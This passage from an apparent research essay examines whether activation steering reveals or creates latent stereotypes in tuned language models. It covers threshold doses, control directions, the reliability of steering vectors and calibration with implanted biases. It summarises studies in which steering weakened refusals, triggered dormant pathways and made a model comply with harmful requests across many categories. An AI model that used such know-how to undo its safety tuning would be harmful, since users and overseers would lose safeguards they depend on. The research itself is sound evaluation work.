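People who ask how deeply tuning changed a model may want to know how easily the biased behaviour could return, not whether the old association still exists somewhere. Depth in this sense means robustness, and a threshold dose is much more directly relevant to that. A model that needs a push of 20% of its activation length to bring the behaviour back is more robust along that direction than one that needs 5%, whatever the reason.

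On this interpretation, researchers need the base model only to work out how much of the robustness came from tuning, not to judge whether a tuned model is fit for use. In the log-odds example, the base model's threshold is −1, so reaching even odds requires steering it away from the stereotype. Tuning moved the threshold to 3 in both A and B, so it added 4 units of robustness along the steering direction.

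A single threshold is still an incomplete measure of robustness. Models A and B happen to reach even odds of a biased answer at the same dose, so a threshold set there can't distinguish them. But at a dose of 1, A gives biased answers 11.9% of the time and B 26.9%, so A is safer if only small disturbances are likely. At a dose of 4, the figures are 73.1% and 62.2%, and B is safer. Which model is more robust therefore depends on how large the disturbances will be in use.

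A model's output could change only under a large push along one stereotype direction, but under a much smaller push along another that nobody tried, so a high threshold can't rule out weaknesses. A low threshold can show a weakness, and the case for taking it seriously is strongest when ordinary prompts have a similar effect, as first names did in the credit decisions that Cyberey and colleagues studied.

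Robustness to steering may also differ from robustness to further training. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on models without safety training. When they fine-tuned on examples of bad answers, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference to how malicious the models became. But when they used reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the models with safety training became substantially less malicious than those without it.

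Researchers don't yet know whether a low threshold dose predicts that a model will easily relearn a stereotype. They could test this by measuring the threshold in several tuned versions of one base model, then counting how many biased training examples it takes to restore the bias in each. If both measures ranked the models in the same order, the dose would be a low-compute way to predict how easily fine-tuning would restore a bias, as well as a measure of robustness to steering.

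## Whether steering reveals bias or creates it

Strong enough steering can make a model say almost anything. When Anthropic amplified a single feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, but this didn't show that it had a latent interest in bridges. A stereotype that appears only under steering may likewise come from the vector rather than the model.

A short calculation shows that the problem is general. After the last layer, a model scores each token $z$ by multiplying the activation $h$ by a stored vector $w_z$. Adding $\alpha w_z$ to the activation raises the score of $z$ by $\alpha\lVert w_z\rVert^2$ and changes the score of any other token $y$ by $\alpha\, w_y \cdot w_z$. If the stored vectors all have the same length, $z$ gains more than every other token, so a large enough $\alpha$ makes it the most likely next token after any prompt. This holds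 whether $z$ is a harmless word such as "teapot" or a slur. Real models have stored vectors of different lengths and rescale their activations, but the result is much the same.

Bias researchers, however, usually compute the vector from the model's own activations on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped text, rather than choosing one to force a particular word. The model must therefore already distinguish the two kinds of text. If steering also keeps the activations within their normal range, later layers should process them much as they process ordinary text. Any bias in the answer would then come from connections the model already has.

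The first half of this reply is weak because the bridge feature also came from Claude's own activations, and any model that understands stereotypes will distinguish stereotyped text from other text, even if it never acts on stereotypes. The reply therefore depends mostly on whether a small push leaves the model in a normal state.

### Whether a small push is normal

A push can stay within the normal range of one quantity and still produce a combination that the model almost never reaches by itself. Suppose a model has one internal quantity $s$ for how stereotyped a text is and another, $c$, for how cautious the answer should be. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, because stereotyped text nearly always calls for caution. Now steering raises $s$ to 2 and leaves $c$ at 0. The distance from the average, allowing for the correlation, is

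$$D = \sqrt{\frac{s^2 - 2\rho s c + c^2}{1-\rho^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{4}{0.19}} \approx 4.6.$$

If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 1 text in 22 is at least 2 standard deviations from average in how stereotyped it is, but only about 1 in 37,000 is as unusual as this combination. The biased answer would depend both on an association the model has and on the absence of the caution that normally comes with it, so saying that steering had simply revealed a bias would be misleading.

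The stereotyped texts contain both bias and caution, so a plain difference in means would raise both, which may be why Lu and Rimsky's vectors produced refusals. Removing more of the caution from a direction makes the steered state less normal.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that several common ways of editing activations push them outside a model's natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways and trigger dormant behaviours, and the paper offers no principled way to tell which has happened. A latent bias is itself a dormant behaviour, so finding one this way isn't necessarily a mistake. It depends on whether any ordinary input would activate the same pathway.

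Better evidence comes from an experiment with a known answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted pathways in language models, then edited the activations and checked which successful edits had worked through those pathways. The planted pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. The paper's detector looks for individual units whose activity goes outside their usual range. When a planted pathway pushed units outside that range, the detector ranked a success that used the pathway above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%.

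The researchers then applied the detector to GPT-2 and Pythia models with nothing planted in them. At most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their usual range. This supports the reply, since edits to an unmodified model mostly seem to use pathways that are active anyway. But these are old models, the edits replaced activations instead of adding a stereotype vector, and the detector could miss a pathway that doesn't show in individual units.

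Optimising an edit made the problem worse. In a task about gender, researchers trained a search to find effective directions. When the planted pathways were present and visible to the detector, 81% to 100% of the search's successes came mainly through those pathways. This is a good reason to be wary of using a direction optimised to produce biased answers as evidence of what the model does without it.

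A mathematical result seems at first to settle the matter against the reply. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt can produce. For two prompts, let $r$ and $r'$ be their activations, let $v$ be the steering vector and let $\Theta$ be the model's weights. Define

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'(\Theta) - (r(\Theta) + v(\Theta)) \rVert^2,$$

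which is 0 only if the second prompt reproduces the steered state exactly. Under their assumptions, $g$ is a kind of smooth function that equals 0 with probability 0 unless it equals 0 everywhere. They construct weights for which it isn't 0, so an exact match has probability 0. Even if a specially chosen vector forced a match at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

However, the proof concerns only exact matches and applies to a push of any size. Even a push of a millionth of the activation's length would produce a state that no prompt matches, although the answers would be the same. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three open-weight models and found a clear gap between the steered activations and those of the closest prompts they found. This result is more informative, but two prompts can lead to the same biased answer through very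 different activations. Mishra and colleagues still seem right to warn that successful steering doesn't by itself show that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt.

### Controls and what they rule out

Matched random directions show whether any push of the same size would have a similar effect. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random push of 20 units typically moves the activation only about 0.3 units along the attitude direction, so any bias it produces must come almost entirely from the general disturbance. Random directions can be too weak a control, though, because they mostly point along directions in which activations hardly vary on ordinary text. Researchers can make a stricter control by shuffling which of the original texts are labeled as stereotyped, then rescaling the new mean difference to the same length. If the attitude direction also produces more bias than this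 control, neither the subject matter nor the format of the texts can explain the difference.

If a random direction produces as much bias as the attitude direction, the attitude direction isn't special, but the model could still have a latent bias. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random vectors weakened refusals. If a fragile refusal hides an intact association, steering in almost any direction might bring out biased answers.

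Directions for unrelated concepts are a stricter control than random ones because the model already uses them. If steering towards anger produces as many insults about older people as steering towards an age stereotype, the insults would be better explained by hostility than by a view about age. Steering equally strongly towards something harmless, such as formal writing or cooking, would test whether steering towards any concept at that strength makes the model less careful about evidence.

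Researchers should also steer in the opposite direction at the same strength. General damage tends to look similar in both directions, whereas a real effect of the attitude should change sign. But this can be hard to see in percentages when the unsteered rate is low. If 6% of answers are stereotyped without steering, and steering shifts the log-odds by 2 in either direction, the rate rises to 32% one way and falls to 0.9% the other. The increase looks five times as large as the decrease only because the rate can't go below zero. Comparing log-odds, or the underlying probabilities, avoids this mistake.

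The most useful control is probably steering towards a neutral attitude that the model was never tuned against. For example, researchers could build a direction from paragraphs claiming that tea drinkers are more patient than coffee drinkers. If the model expresses this opinion at a dose of 10% and a racial stereotype at the same dose, the test shows only that steering easily changes which opinions the model expresses. A much lower dose for the stereotype would suggest that the model already had some inclination towards it. A higher dose could mean that tuning added resistance or that the stereotype was weak to begin with.

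This control approximates the steering strength that a model without the disposition would need. It is imperfect because tuned models may object to sweeping claims about any group of people, including tea drinkers. The neutral statements should also resemble the stereotypes in length, certainty and specificity.

Researchers can avoid mistaking a general loss of caution for a preference between groups by separately counting stereotyped answers, answers that favour the other group, refusals (including "not enough information") and invalid answers. Hashmi and colleagues saw such a loss of caution under constant steering.

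Finally, researchers can look for ordinary prompts that produce the same bias. They have to exclude prompts that ask for it, such as an instruction to answer as a bigot, because those prompts would introduce the bias themselves, as a steering vector might. Changing a name, dialect or home town is a fairer test, and changing first names produced a bias similar to the one Cyberey and colleagues found by steering in their credit task.

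The evidence is even stronger if steering and prompting affect the same questions. Suppose steering changes the answers to 40 of 400 questions, and swapping the names in the prompts changes the answers to 12. If the two sets were unrelated, only about 1 of the 12 should be among the 40. An overlap of 10 would be hard to explain unless both methods were acting on something already in the model. Failing to find prompts that have the same effect as steering is much weaker evidence that steering created the bias, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

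### Reading the results

The invented results below are for 400 questions, each about two people, where the answer is never in the text. The model can name the person who fits the stereotype, name the other person or decline to answer. The figures for random directions are averages over 20 directions.

| Dose | Attitude: stereotyped | Attitude: other | Attitude: declined | Attitude: invalid | Random: stereotyped | Random: other | Random: declined | Random: invalid |
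|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 4% | 92% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 92% | 0% |
| 5% | 12% | 5% | 83% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 92% | 0% |
| 10% | 27% | 8% | 64% | 1% | 6% | 6% | 87% | 1% |
| 20% | 38% | 24% | 30% | 8% | 17% | 16% | 60% | 7% |
| 40% | 27% | 26% | 5% | 42% | 28% | 27% | 6% | 39% |

The result at a dose of 10% is the most informative. The attitude direction produces 27% stereotyped answers, compared with 6% for random directions, and almost every answer is valid. The gap between stereotyped answers and answers naming the other person is 19 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. Random directions produce no gap, so the attitude direction has a more specific effect than just disturbing the model.

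At a dose of 20%, the stereotyped answers rise to 38%, but the gap shrinks to 14 points. The model declines less often and more often picks between the two people at random, as it also does under random steering. A threshold of 30% stereotyped answers would fall between these two doses, where some of the increase comes from the model guessing instead of declining. A better threshold would be a gap of, say, 10 points over random steering.

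At a dose of 40%, the attitude direction no longer outperforms the random ones. About two-fifths of the model's answers under the attitude direction are invalid, and the rest are split almost evenly between the two people. This dose is past the coherence limit, so these answers aren't evidence for or against bias and don't undermine the result at 10%.

Pinto used a similar comparison to decide which doses to trust. He set the upper limit at the first dose past the peak effect where the real direction was no longer distinguishable from matched random ones. That limit would remove the 40% row from the table but keep the 20% row, so researchers still need to check how often the model declines.

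The averages for the random directions could also hide one with a large gap. If one of the 20 had a gap of 21 points at a dose of 10%, the attitude direction's 19-point gap would be much less notable. If the attitude direction were just another random direction, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of having the largest gap. With only five random directions, the smallest number Pinto used for each case, the chance would be 1 in 6.

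Even if the stereotype direction clearly outperforms random directions, that doesn't show that the model had the bias before steering. If the direction about tea drinkers also produced a 19-point gap at 10%, the stereotype would be no easier to bring out than an opinion the model presumably never held. A gap of only 3 points from the tea direction would be decent evidence that the model already leaned toward the stereotype, provided the two sets of questions were equally easy.

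### How reliably directions work

The rates in such a table are averages, and steering often moves individual answers the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave the first broad account of this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of questions, mostly about personality and the behaviour of AI systems, on two chat models that are now old. For each question, they tried seven steering strengths and fitted a line to show how the gap between the scores of the target answer and its alternative changed with strength. In several sets, almost half the slopes were negative, meaning that steering made the target answer less likely.

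Tan and colleagues randomised which answers were A and B when they built the vectors, but the letter of the target answer still affected the results. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for each letter, as well as balancing the letters in the source texts.

They also found that how well steering worked depended mostly on the set of questions. Steering tended to work well on the same sets in both models, although one came from Meta and the other from Alibaba. If this is also true of stereotypes, a threshold dose may reflect the questions as much as the model. The result doesn't rule out a role for the model, though, because the two models probably learned from much of the same web text and could have had similar dispositions.

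Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why some sets of questions work better, using 36 of them on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way overall, and between 3% and 50% in individual sets. Two measurements predicted the outcome. One was how closely the difference within each pair of texts pointed in the same direction as the average difference. The other was how well the two kinds of text separated along that direction:

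$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average projections of the two kinds of text and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 4 units apart and both standard deviations are 1, $d'$ is 4. If the standard deviations are 4, it is only 1, and many texts of one kind lie among texts of the other.

Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. In a bias test, a high threshold could therefore reflect a badly fitting direction rather than a weak disposition. Researchers should at least report both of his measurements for every stereotype before comparing thresholds.

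He also built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour could be nearly perpendicular, with a cosine as low as 0.07. They still had similar average effects and tended to succeed on the same sets of questions, but within a set they often worked on different questions. Two researchers could therefore report similar thresholds for "the same" bias while pushing the model in almost unrelated directions and changing different answers. If several vectors built in different ways changed the same answers, that would be much stronger evidence that the model has a stable disposition.

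Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reached a different conclusion about separation. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and famous people, and another model scored the answers. The distance between the two sets of activations was almost uncorrelated with how strongly the steered model showed a behaviour ($r$ = −0.045). This may not contradict Braun, whose measure divides the distance by the spread. In the example above, the distance is 4 in both cases, so distance alone would not distinguish them.

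For most behaviours, the trait score rose at low steering strengths, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout, although some formatting habits benefited from stronger steering. A bias score could therefore fall as steering gets stronger because the answers are deteriorating, even if the attitude is still having its full effect.

Comparing steering with prompting shows that steering along one direction can miss information a model already has. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and a prompt describing the trait scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The model plainly had the information about these figures, because a prompt could bring it out. A steering vector could likewise miss a stereotype that is present in a model, especially one that involves several facts about a group.

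Steering also raised hallucination by more than 60 points over prompting, which Bas and Novak take as a sign that latent failures are easy to access. Some of the increase may come from damage caused by steering. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 with prompts, and a model whose answers drift from the question may well make up more.

### Misbehaviour beyond the target

Steering can also change far more than the researcher intended. Cao and colleagues took a vector from the differences between Qwen3.5-27B, a tuned model, and a copy trained to write insecure code. Adding the vector to the original model made it comply with harmful requests in all 16 categories they tested, most of which had nothing to do with programming. The share of coherent, harmful answers rose from 0% to 23.3% on one benchmark and from 0% to 35.3% on the other. The copy trained on insecure code gave such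 answers somewhat less often, at 19.8% and 28.7%.

They also varied the steering strength on one of the benchmarks, which has 313 requests. The share of answers that were both coherent and harmful rose from 0.32% at a strength of 1 to 8.63% at 2 and 37.38% at 2.5. It then fell to 12.78% at 3 and to zero at 5, where only four of the 313 answers were coherent. A researcher who tested only strengths 1 and 5 would have found almost no coherent, harmful answers, because the steering was too weak at 1 and made nearly all the answers incoherent at 5.

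These benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests, not stereotyped judgements. Still, the result is another reason for caution when a steered model makes a racist remark, because the remark could be part of a general shift towards bad behaviour. Researchers could check by asking the steered model about theft or medical safety. If those answers also get worse, the test hasn't isolated an attitude towards race. Researchers could also steer the model along a direction for general misconduct to see how much racism appears without any vector about race.

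As a control, the study used a vector from a copy trained on secure code. At the same strength, this vector produced no harmful answers, and nearly every answer was coherent. So the effect doesn't arise from just any vector obtained from training on code. But Cao and colleagues didn't rescale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have changed the model's activations less.

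The secure-code copy gave harmful answers to 9.9% and 15.0% of requests on the two benchmarks, although its vector had no such effect on the original model. Training had changed the copy's behaviour in some way that steering did not reproduce. This is another reason not to conclude that a disposition is absent just because steering doesn't bring it out.

The usual defence of steering doesn't fully apply to this experiment, because half of the comparison came from a copy of the model whose weights had changed. The original model almost never behaved this way, so it seems more natural to say that the vector transferred an effect of the copy's training than that it revealed a hidden tendency to cause harm. Computing a bias vector from a base model and adding it to the tuned version raises the same problem.

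### Calibrating the test with an implanted bias

Researchers could test what a dose means most directly on models whose training history they know. They could take several copies of one base model and train half of them on text in which people from an invented country are always late, and the other half on the same text with the lateness spread evenly across countries. They would then tune all the copies in the same way until none showed the bias in its ordinary answers. Someone who didn't know which copies were which would steer each one towards the stereotype and record its threshold dose.

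Suppose the five copies with the implanted bias have thresholds of 6%, 7%, 7%, 8% and 11%, and the five without it have thresholds of 9%, 12%, 13%, 13% and 15%. There are 25 ways to pair a copy from the first group with one from the second, and the copy with the implanted bias has the lower threshold in 24 of them, or 96%. A figure near 50%, the level expected by chance, would mean that the dose can't be used to tell whether the model learned the bias.

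A steering direction built from text about the invented country might supply the missing association to the copies that never learned it. A direction built from text about late people in general would be safer. Researchers should scale it to the same size relative to the activations in every copy, and repeat the test with random directions and with a stereotype they didn't implant.

BiasGym already provides a way to implant a bias. Islam and colleagues added one new token to a model and trained only the vectors the model uses to read and write that token. They used the same 500 stereotyped paragraphs as for their steering vector. Human annotators checked 150 paragraphs across five stereotypes and judged 94.5% of them biased. After training on the stereotype about lateness, the model could write a headline blaming low productivity on people who always arrive late. For calibration, researchers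 could train a second token on the unbiased counterparts that Islam and colleagues wrote for their steering vector, then compare the two tokens within the same model.

Islam and colleagues implanted biases to find and remove them. They steered away from the stereotype without rescaling the vector, so this part of their work doesn't test whether the steering strength needed to bring a bias back can distinguish a model that learned it from one that didn't. Their implanted bias is also visible whenever the new token appears. To imitate a latent bias, researchers would have to tune the model until it rejected the stereotype, then use some method other than steering to check that the association was still there.

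The models that Glass and colleagues edited also have a known history, but the edits changed refusals and answer length, not stereotypes. It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole procedure for a social bias.

Even a successful calibration would apply most directly to biases like the implanted one. A bias learned from 500 paragraphs about an invented country is much narrower than a stereotype that appears in millions of training sentences, mixed with jokes, history and arguments against it. Researchers could start to address this difference by implanting the same bias with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 paragraphs, placing some of them early in pretraining, and checking whether the threshold dose falls as the bias becomes more established.
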